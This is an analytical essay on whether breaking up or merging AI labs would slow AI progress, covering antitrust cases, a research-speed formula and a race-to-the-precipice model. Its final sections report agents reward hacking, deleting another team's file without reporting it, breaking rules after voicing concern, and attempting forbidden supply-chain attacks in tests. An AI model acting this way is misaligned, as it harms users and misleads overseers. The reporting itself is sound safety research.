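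Ramzanali and Wheeler would regulate access instead of breaking companies up. Regulators could extend the pair's proposed nondiscrimination rule for model providers to cloud companies, which would then have to offer chips to other developers on the same terms as to their own laboratories. Developers would keep their investors, and no company would have to divest anything. But the rule would be difficult to enforce when chips are scarce. If Google had enough TPUs for only one large training run, a regulator would have to decide whether Google had a fair reason to choose Gemini over Claude.

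### What authorities have tried

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2024. A year later, its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to Sharma, the report explains how exchanging cloud services for shares binds promising developers to companies they might otherwise displace, and makes it harder for independent laboratories and new cloud companies to compete. The report did not order any company to change its contracts. Lina Khan, who led the FTC at the time, said in November 2026 that the shareholdings created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

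British regulators examined the same partnerships and blocked none. The Competition and Markets Authority took from December 2023 to March 2025 to decide that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation under merger law.

The American government came closer to forcing a separation in its case against Google's search business. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. That November the government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its investments in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that losing Google as an investor would make it harder to raise money and would help larger competitors.

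The government dropped the request in March 2025, saying that a ban on such investments could have unintended consequences for AI. It asked instead for advance notice of future investments. In September 2025 Mehta let Google keep Chrome but prohibited exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine and its Gemini app. He also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the case, because AI companies were in a better position to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government filed its own appeal the next month.

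| Date | The Google search case | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | The government sues | GPT-3 is five months old, and Anthropic does not exist |
| August 2024 | Google loses on the main question | OpenAI is about to release o1, its first reasoning model |
| November 2024 | The government asks for the sale of AI investments | Anthropic has not yet introduced Claude Code |
| March 2025 | The government drops that request | Claude Code is a month old |
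| September 2025 | The judge chooses the remedies | GPT-5 is a month old |
| Early 2026 | Both sides appeal | Gemini 3 is about two months old |

The Google case took almost five years to reach a decision on remedies, and the Bell breakup took more than nine years from the lawsuit to the day it took effect. If the government sued over an AI partnership in December 2026 and the case moved as quickly as Google's, a judge would choose the remedies around October 2031. By then, OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would have ended, and Microsoft's license would have about a year left. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have risen by about 68 points if it kept rising at its recent pace of 14 points a year.

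Companies may also change their contracts before a court can rule on them. Microsoft gave up its exclusive license to OpenAI's technology in April 2026 without a court order. Monopoly cases can also fail because the market changes while they are under way. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It lost in November 2025, when the judge considered the growth of competitors such as TikTok and found that Meta did not have a monopoly at that time.

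Some effects would come much sooner than a breakup. Investors could react as soon as the government filed a lawsuit, and Anthropic's objection in the Google case shows that it expected such a reaction. Partners might settle or change their contracts to avoid a trial. Congress could require separation by law without a court first finding a monopoly, but companies would need time to comply and could challenge the law.

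### Could separate suppliers slow AI down?

AI Impacts considers AI easier to slow when a different company controls each stage of development. In its hypothetical example, one company makes the chips, another maintains the operating systems, a third collects training data, a fourth trains models and a fifth adapts them for use. AI Impacts doubts that any one of them could stop progress completely, because there are several ways to improve AI. But one cautious company would be enough to make progress harder for the others, whereas a company that owned every stage could continue for as long as its leaders wanted.

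The argument depends on each stage having only one company, but cloud computing has several. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and has spent years building software that distributes its work among different types of chips. If Amazon refused to supply it, Anthropic would lose time and pay more, but it could turn to the others. Separating the cloud companies from AI developers would not give any cloud company a veto unless the cloud companies also merged or agreed to act together.

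Chips come closer to the bottleneck AI Impacts has in mind. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-center graphics chips in early 2024. Google and Amazon have since made it easier to avoid Nvidia by supplying AI developers with their own chips. A breakup that stopped cloud companies from designing chips could therefore give Nvidia more power to slow everyone else. But Nvidia earns money by selling chips, so it would have little commercial reason to use that power.

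Anthropic's current contracts make slowing down expensive. If it paused training for a year, it would still owe minimum payments to three cloud companies. It might also miss the revenue targets attached to Google's financing, which would let Google delay the money. Forcing Google and Amazon to sell their shares would not change the minimum payments, and investors who replaced Google might want the same revenue growth. To make a pause cheaper, a separation order would also have to change the computing contracts, for example by letting a developer postpone payments while it stopped training for safety reasons.

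## Dividing OpenAI in two: a worked estimate

In October 2025 an Axios interviewer asked Senator Bernie Sanders whether he thought the government should break up OpenAI, and he answered, "I do." Axios reported no plan for dividing the company. Sanders might have wanted two competing laboratories, a research laboratory separate from ChatGPT, or an OpenAI without Microsoft as a shareholder, and each would affect AI progress differently.

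Tangermann, in *Bernie Sanders Calls for Breakup of OpenAI*, reports that Sanders feared massive job losses and wanted to see small businesses develop. These reasons had little to do with the pace of research. OpenAI replied that it competes with much larger companies and has grown because people find its products useful. At ten years old, OpenAI would be an unusually young company to break up. AT&T was 99 when it had to split.

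Sanders has since turned to other remedies, neither of which would divide a company. In June 2026 he proposed a one-time tax that would move half the shares of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI into a public fund with votes and board seats (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*). In September he called for a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence (Axios, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). The public fund might weaken competition, since it would own half of three rival laboratories and gain little when one took customers from another.

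An even split of OpenAI into two competing labs is the easiest breakup to estimate. The calculation needs several invented numbers, so it is more useful for showing which facts matter than for predicting the length of any delay.

### What a court would have to divide

*OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent far more than it earned in 2025. The table combines the article's financial figures with Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's computing power, about half of which went to research and training.

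| | OpenAI | Each of two equal successors |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 1.74 million | 0.87 million |
| Part used for research and training | About 0.87 million | About 0.44 million |
| Revenue, 2025 | $13 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Total spending, 2025 | $34 billion | $17 billion |
| Research and development spending, 2025 | $19 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Code and model weights | One set | A full copy |

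Each successor would have had less compute than Anthropic or Meta's lab and somewhat more than SpaceXAI. It would also have needed $10.5 billion a year from investors. OpenAI could raise that much easily, since it raised $122 billion in one round in 2026, but investors might be less willing to fund two companies selling nearly the same product.

OpenAI rents almost all its chips, so a court would mostly divide contracts. Its suppliers would have to accept two customers in place of one, each with half the revenue to back its commitments. A large cluster built to train one model may be hard to share, and only one successor could keep the name ChatGPT. The estimate leaves out these problems and the months both companies would lose to reorganizing, so it is too favorable to the successors.

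### A formula for research speed

Suppose a court divides a laboratory into n equal successors and the total amount of money, staff and compute stays the same. Each successor's research speed, compared with the undivided laboratory's, is then

n^(−λ) × [1 + σ(n − 1)]

The first parameter, λ, measures how much a laboratory gains from more research input. Doubling both its staff and its compute multiplies its rate of discovery by 2^λ, so the rate doubles if λ is 1 but rises by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5. λ might be below 1 because some of the new researchers try ideas that their colleagues would have tried anyway.

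The second, σ, is the share of another successor's findings that a laboratory can use. A finding counts only if the laboratory had not already made it and learns of it.

If λ is 0.5, each of the two successors makes discoveries at 0.71 times OpenAI's old rate. If σ is 0.2, each also learns a fifth of what the other discovers, which adds 0.14, bringing the total to 0.85 times the old rate.

| | σ = 0 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Break-even σ |
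|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.25 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| λ = 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.68 |
| λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The break-even value is 2^λ − 1, the proportion by which the second half of the laboratory's staff and chips, before the breakup, increased what the first half would have discovered alone. When λ is 0.5, this is 41 percent. A breakup speeds up a successor's research only if the successor learns more that is new and useful from its competitor than it learned from the same people when they were colleagues.

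That condition is hard to meet, because competitors, unlike colleagues, usually can't see each other's code. It is still possible, since two independent companies might try more varied ideas than two teams under the same managers, as the successors of IG Farben seem to have done. If 80 percent of a competitor's findings were new and 60 percent of those leaked, σ would be 0.48 and research would be slightly faster than before.

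### How fast returns to research diminish

Nobody has a good estimate of λ for an AI laboratory. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include the same parameter in their model of AI research and call it a parallelization penalty. They assume it is at most 1 but do not estimate it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to estimating λ. It takes algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, to be tripling each year. Research input has grown at about the same rate, so the paper puts the long-run return to research at about 1. But this figure combines λ with how quickly further improvements become harder to find, so it fits a λ of 1 if they become harder quickly and a λ of 0.5 if they do so more slowly.

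The same paper suggests a simple survey. AI companies could ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with double the researchers, double the compute, or double both. The last answer would be a direct estimate of 2^λ. Managers might guess badly, and they would have reason to exaggerate if they thought a court would read the survey.

Returns may diminish faster as AI does more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. If that is typical, halving the number of agents would slow a laboratory only slightly. But two successors using copies of the same agents would probably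 find the same easy improvements, so σ would be low as well.

### How much one laboratory learns from another

How quickly followers catch up is indirect evidence about σ. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer, the newsletter Interconnects estimated that the gap, previously put at six to nine months (a disputed figure), had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

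Followers also do this with much less compute. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scores 148. Moonshot trained its model with about an eleventh as much compute, although the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative. Cunningham and colleagues find that the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold. At that rate, Kimi K2.5 should have scored about 16 points below GPT-5 if both companies had used equally good methods. Better methods compensated for nearly all of that gap, and Moonshot is unlikely to have invented them all.

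Public benchmarks may understate how far followers lag, however. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. That analysis predates Kimi K3. A follower can also catch up by training on the leading model's answers, which copies what the model can do without revealing how its developer achieved it. Equally advanced developers at the frontier would gain less from this than a follower does.

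Goldstein and Salib expect fast following to continue indefinitely, and they conclude that the best response to market power in AI may be to do nothing for now. But they also argue that even leading experts disagree about the path to better AI, so the only way to find out who is right is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. If so, independent laboratories would often discover things the others had not, and a breakup would look better than it does under the low values of σ.

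Goldstein and Salib do not consider the case of someone who wants progress to slow down. They say they sympathize with concerns about existential risk but regard them as separate from the question of market power.

### Whether chips or researchers are the bottleneck

A successor might have plenty of researchers and too few chips, or the reverse. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well one can replace the other, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries.

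The two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether compute and researchers can replace each other. In the first, compute per employee rises by about 2.6 percent for every 1 percent increase in salaries relative to the price of compute, so laboratories can easily substitute one for the other. The second counts how many experiments near the size of the latest AI models a laboratory can afford. Laboratories have kept paying for these experiments even as they become more expensive with model size, so by this measure researchers cannot replace them at all.

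The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that it always equaled a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, which is that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments and other research took 90 percent.

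Whether chips or researchers are scarcer matters less if each successor gets half of both, because every researcher then has as much compute as before. It becomes important if one successor later has more chips per researcher than the other, for instance because most of the best researchers move to one while the other keeps the chip contracts. It also matters if a successor can raise money for salaries but cannot find more chips.

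### The training delay

A lab with half the compute also has less to train its next model with, even if its research goes well. If its compute grows g-fold every year, as it would have without the breakup, it will reach the amount the undivided lab would have had today in ln 2 / ln g years, which is the time its compute takes to double.

| Growth in compute | Where the figure comes from | Delay after halving |
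|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months |
| 4-fold a year | All of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 2025 | 6 months |
| 2.5-fold a year | Computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | 9 months |

The first and last figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The five-fold figure most directly describes growth in the largest training runs. The 2.5-fold figure measures sales across the industry, and it would apply to a single laboratory only if that laboratory could no longer increase its share of the world's chips. That could happen within a few years, because Epoch AI expects the leading laboratories to take much more of the available supply. A breakup would then cause a longer delay than it would today.

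The delay happens only once. If both successors kept increasing their training compute at the old rate, they would stay about five or six months behind the undivided laboratory's schedule.

Their models would lag by somewhat less, because better methods can partly make up for missing compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that halving training compute lowers a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about four months of progress.

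Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of compute for research and development and allocates them as it did in 2024. A successor could still train a full-size model.

| | Final training run | Experiments | Full-size experiments it could afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided OpenAI | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| Successor training a half-size model | 5 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Successor training a full-size model | 10 | 40 | 4 |

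The successor could avoid the training delay altogether by moving 5 of its 45 experiment units to training, so the formula looks too pessimistic, at least for the first model after a breakup. But its experiments would then be small compared with the model they were meant to improve. It could run only four experiments at full size. If it trained a half-size model instead, it could run nine at that model's size, as many as OpenAI could at full size. Having so few full-size experiments would badly hurt the successor's research if Whitfill and Wu's second model is right.

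The way OpenAI divides its compute has probably also changed since 2024. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Why small laboratories may gain less from new methods

Both calculations assume that a new method is equally useful at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers tested individual improvements to language-model training and found that most saved little compute. Together, these modest improvements accounted for only about a tenth of all progress at the amounts of compute developers used in 2023.

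Two changes mattered much more, and both work better with more compute: the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team estimates that the efficiency of training on text improved 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Each successor, with half of OpenAI's chips, would therefore benefit less from its own discoveries.

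How much it would lose is hard to say. A frontier laboratory with half its compute would still be far above the small scale in that comparison, and the successors would inherit the two big improvements. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. A laboratory with fewer chips might look for methods that make better use of them, as some university researchers already do.

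### Putting the two effects together

A successor's slower research would leave its algorithms behind the undivided laboratory's, but the gap would eventually stop widening if research input kept growing as before. Improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better, so the laboratory that has made fewer of them has easier ones left.

The next table shows that distance for a λ of 0.5, using Cunningham and colleagues' long-run return of 1. It then adds the 4.5 points lost to smaller training runs and converts the total to months at 14 points a year.

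| Share of the other successor's findings that is new and arrives (σ) | Change from research | Change from training compute | Total | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 points | −4.5 points | −9.0 points | 7.7 months |
| 0.2 | −2.1 points | −4.5 points | −6.6 points | 5.7 months |
| 0.41 | 0 | −4.5 points | −4.5 points | 3.9 months |
| 0.7 | +2.4 points | −4.5 points | −2.1 points | 1.8 months |

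The training loss would appear with the first new models. The research loss would build up slowly, reaching half its final size after about 15 months.

Each successor ends up behind in every row, even where the breakup speeds up research, but the longest delay is less than eight months. These delays are modest for a company that has lost half of everything except its knowledge, because chips and algorithms have both been improving quickly.

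The feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe, in which better models speed up research on the next ones, could make the setback much larger. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this loop would sustain an acceleration by itself if each extra point on the index made research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent, or three-fifths of that threshold. Losing one point would then lead to the loss of another 0.6 points through slower research, then another 0.36, and so on, for a total loss of 2.5 points. The successor in the second row would eventually be 16 or 17 points behind, which is more than a year of progress.

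This is probably too pessimistic for now. The 9 percent comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that is very likely an overestimate, but that the true figure is rising. Above the threshold, a successor would keep falling further behind, so a breakup that would set both halves back a few months today might leave them unable to compete at the frontier if it came later.

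### More money or harder work

The formula holds total resources fixed, but two companies might raise more money than one. If each successor's research input grows by a factor of m, its speed is multiplied by m^λ. With λ at 0.5 and σ at 0.2, each successor would need 39 percent more research input to match OpenAI's old speed. At OpenAI's 2025 budget, that is about $3.7 billion a year each, or $7.4 billion together, which is small compared with the $122 billion OpenAI raised in 2026.

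Investors might pay for the chips if they thought either half of OpenAI could win. But if the two halves got those chips by outbidding Anthropic, they would recover partly by slowing Anthropic down.

Harder work would help much less. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If competition made everyone work 10 percent longer, total research input would rise by roughly 3 percent and research speed by less than 2 percent. Competition could have a larger effect by changing what people work on, for example if managers canceled weak projects sooner, but the formula can't predict that.

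### Dividing one leader or all of them

OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly tied for the best model in November 2026. If a court had divided OpenAI then, Anthropic would have kept advancing the frontier at close to the same speed.

The public would still lose a little, but much less than either successor would. Suppose two tied laboratories each release a model every six months, alternating so that a new one appears every three months. The best available model is then 1.5 months old on average. If one laboratory falls behind, that average rises to three months, which sets the frontier back by about six weeks.

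Anthropic might even speed up, since it could learn from two laboratories instead of one. The formula extends to three equal leaders that learn from one another at the same rate. This table again uses a λ of 0.5 and compares research speeds with those before any breakup.

| | σ = 0 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI divided: each successor | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
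| OpenAI divided: each undivided rival | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| All three divided: each successor | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.18 |

The bottom row, for dividing all three leaders, is the least reliable, especially on the right. Each successor would break even on research at a σ of only 0.19, because it would have five other laboratories to learn from. But the formula counts every laboratory's findings as equally new, and six laboratories would repeat one another more often than three. They might also publish less.

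The training delay is a stronger reason to expect slower progress if every leader is divided, because no leader would still be training at full scale. The best model would then arrive about four months late unless the successors cut back on experiments to keep their training runs large. At the end of 2025, Meta's laboratory used more than half as much compute as any of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so splitting each of those three in half would have made Meta the largest developer.

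American courts could not divide the Chinese developers. If those developers are about four months behind and keep their present pace, they would reach the frontier at about the time the American successors were releasing their first smaller models. The breakup could then delay progress in the world's best model by little more than four months. But the Chinese developers might not keep that pace, because they have caught up partly by learning from the companies the court would have divided.

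## The opposite proposal: one Western AGI project

Some people who worry about competition between AI developers want to merge the companies instead of breaking them up. Under their proposal, the American government would combine the leading Western developers into one project to build AGI, or shut down all of them except the leader. Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind was a small version of this, although Google already owned both.

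Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note. By "Western" they mostly mean American, because they see no plausible AGI developer outside the United States and China. Many of their arguments also apply to breakups, in reverse. If pooling chips would speed up research, for example, dividing them should slow it down.

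### Pooled chips and a single management

The best reason to expect a merger to speed up progress is computing power. The five largest American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a merged project could train a model of a given size about nine months before OpenAI could.

That gain would come only once. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merged project to be more bureaucratic and think having fewer projects could reduce innovation. If the merged project advanced 20 percent more slowly than the separate companies would have, it would lose its nine-month head start in almost four years. At half their speed, it would lose the head start in about a year and a half.

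One reader of the analysis thought that a merger would slow research down massively, citing nuclear fusion as an example. In the 1960s many groups were working on fusion and learning quickly. Supporters of one design, the tokamak, then won most of the government funding by arguing for a single big machine over many small ones, and progress slowed drastically. Another reader replied that fusion was waiting for better magnets, materials and electronics, so the difficulty may have led to centralization rather than the other way around. The first reader suspected that a much better design exists and that nobody found it because the money went to the tokamak. Nobody can check this, so the fusion example illustrates the risk of losing variety but is weak evidence of how much a merger would slow AI research.

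The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a weak counterexample. As the same reader pointed out, almost nobody in the West was working on a bomb beforehand, so the government was starting a field rather than merging existing projects. AI developers, by contrast, already have plenty of money and strong reasons to hurry.

Another objection was that progress depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire and how to fix a failing training run. The best-run of several competing companies sets the pace, whereas a single project has only one chance to be well run. When Google's models were late in 2026, customers could turn to Anthropic or OpenAI, but customers of a single project would have had to wait. The analysis's defender tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow development than speed it up, but could imagine thinking otherwise if the project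 had far more compute.

A merger could also widen the gap between the best model and the best one the public can use. Competing companies need to sell their good models quickly, while a single project could keep its best models to itself. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. They admit this would be less reliable than real competition, because the project could later change the policy.

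### The race with China

Hadshar and Davidson think the pressure on the United States to race depends mainly on how far ahead of China it is. A country with a long lead can slow down once its models become dangerous. Faster American progress could therefore reduce racing later.

If a merger added nine months to the present lead over China of about four months, there would be enough time for a one-year pause. But China could merge its own developers in response, try harder to steal American model weights, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Pausing would also be politically difficult for a project that the government had set up to beat China, however far ahead it was.

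The same reasoning should worry people who support breakups in order to slow AI down. Splitting up all three leading American companies might eliminate most of their lead over China, and American developers might then feel they had no time left for safety work.

### Power and security

Hadshar and Davidson object to a merger mainly because it would concentrate power, not because of its effect on speed. A single project would have more resources than any AI company has today and would work closely with the government, and no Western competitor would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing. Hadshar and Davidson worry especially about a coup by people who control the only advanced models, and about "secret loyalties," hidden biases that make an AI system serve its developers or some other small group.

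The effect on security is less clear. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help defending them. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, its many employees and buildings could give attackers more ways in.

One reader replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Suppose each of three companies has a 10 percent chance of losing its model weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses them is 27 percent. Merging the companies would reduce the risk even if the merged project had a 20 percent chance of losing its weights. A horizontal breakup would have the opposite effect, because both successors would start with copies of the same weights and a thief would need to break into only one of them.

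### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, and they write, "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be." They stress this uncertainty more than their best guess, which is that a merger would be bad because it would concentrate power. They expect China to respond by speeding up, and they think regulation could control much of the harm from competition between Western companies.

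They also explain what would change their minds: several projects might be impossible to protect from theft, regulation might fail to restrain them, or China might lack the chips to respond, in which case a merger would lengthen the American lead. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10 percent, which is lower than many other estimates. Someone who considers that risk much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a more careful project.

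Hadshar and Davidson think the rules a project operates under matter more than the number of projects. A merged project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with private companies. Separate companies could be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

Another of their suggestions resembles compulsory licensing. The leader would have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold, so a tenfold gap equals about ten months of progress. Several developers are already less than ten months behind the leader, so the rule would do little today, but it could stop one company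 from pulling far ahead.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical reason to expect more developers to increase the danger. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

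A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a competitor's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its competitor's. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing only its own s, both choose the same s and each wins half the time. If a team lowers its s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth s, so the team gains 0.01 × s. But the chance of disaster if it wins also rises by 0.01, and it wins half the time, so it loses 0.01 × 0.5. The gain and the loss are equal when s is 0.5, so each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

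With n teams, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. At the same settings, the risk is 67 percent with three teams, 75 percent with four and 80 percent with five. Cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many competitors it has. The cost falls, however, because a team that wins less often is less likely to be the one that causes the disaster.

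The results also depend on what the teams know. The table shows the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

More information makes the race more dangerous here. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of 0.3. This fits Hadshar and Davidson's argument that a country with a longer lead can be more careful.

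Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four competitors than one. In every version, the teams all give up some safety, but the most capable team still wins.

In the model, a merger lowers the risk and a breakup raises it if enmity stays the same. Suppose the three leading American developers and China count as four equal teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with μ and e at 1. Merging the Americans would leave two teams and lower the risk from 75 to 50 percent, while splitting OpenAI would make five and raise it to 80 percent. But the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so a merger that made China more hostile might not reduce it. If a merger cut the number of teams from four to two but doubled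 enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would stay at 50 percent.

These percentages come from a simple model without dates and are not forecasts. A team that takes fewer precautions would presumably finish sooner, but Armstrong and colleagues do not estimate by how much, so their result is more about safety effort than the pace of progress. Like the processor and disk-drive models, their model adds a team without taking anything from the others.

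### When competition improves safety

In the model, safety can only make a team less likely to win. In practice it can also help a team win, which Hadshar and Davidson call a race to the top. Customers may prefer a safer product, and companies may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors.

Suppose we change the model so that customers' preference for safer products makes up for half of what a team loses by being careful, and the team with the highest c − s/2 wins. In the original example, in which teams know nobody's capability, the chance of disaster would fall from 50 percent to zero with two teams, and from 80 to 60 percent with five. If customers made up for the whole loss, every team would choose complete safety, however many competitors it had.

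Customers can reward only the safety they notice. A company whose coding agent deletes people's files will soon lose business, but buyers cannot easily tell whether a model is slightly more likely to help someone make a biological weapon. Competition is therefore better at fixing everyday failures than at preventing rare disasters, and preventing those disasters would have to depend more on regulation.

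Competitors can also find each other's mistakes. In early summer 2025, OpenAI tested two of Anthropic's models while Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Anthropic said no single research team could explore every useful idea for such tests, VentureBeat reported. A merged project could assign some of its staff to look for problems, but they would have the same employer as the people they were checking.

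### Comparing models from different developers

If competition generally made AI less safe, one might expect the companies fighting hardest for the lead to build the worst-behaved models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, provides a rough test by measuring how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a problem known as reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion when it finished.

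Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios. The table shows nine of them.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
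| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from the same company can differ about as much as models from different companies. Two of Google's models are 55 percentage points apart, while the whole field spans 62. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. All these companies compete in the same market, so the number of competitors cannot explain such different results. How a developer trains each model seems to matter a great deal, and putting every model under one management would not make them all equally safe.

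OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's closest competitors, yet they built the seven models that cheated least. This counts against the idea that fierce competition always produces badly behaved models. But the two companies have a lot of money and skilled staff, and they might have done as well or better with fewer competitors.

Models from developers further from the lead generally cheated more often. Faisal reports that the four open-weight models cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs, and Grok 4.7 even more often. This resembles the version of the race model in which weak teams take the most risks. If that is the reason, a breakup that left two weakened successors could harm safety more than the arrival of a strong new company. Google doesn't fit the pattern, since it is one of the three leading developers but made the model that cheated most.

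A better test would compare cheating rates before and after the number of developers changed. Gray Swan's results cover only one point in time, and some are imprecise, such as the one for Opus 5.5, which has a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The ranking also depends on the kind of safety. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. OpenAI and Anthropic do not always do well. The Decoder reports that every frontier model in a set of cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about breaking the rules and then broke them anyway. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the AI monitor looking for it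 may have missed some cases.

Behavior can also get worse from one model to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attempted forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The tests measure different things, so the low cheating rate does not prove that OpenAI fixed the problem.

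## The 2026 dispute over an agreed slowdown

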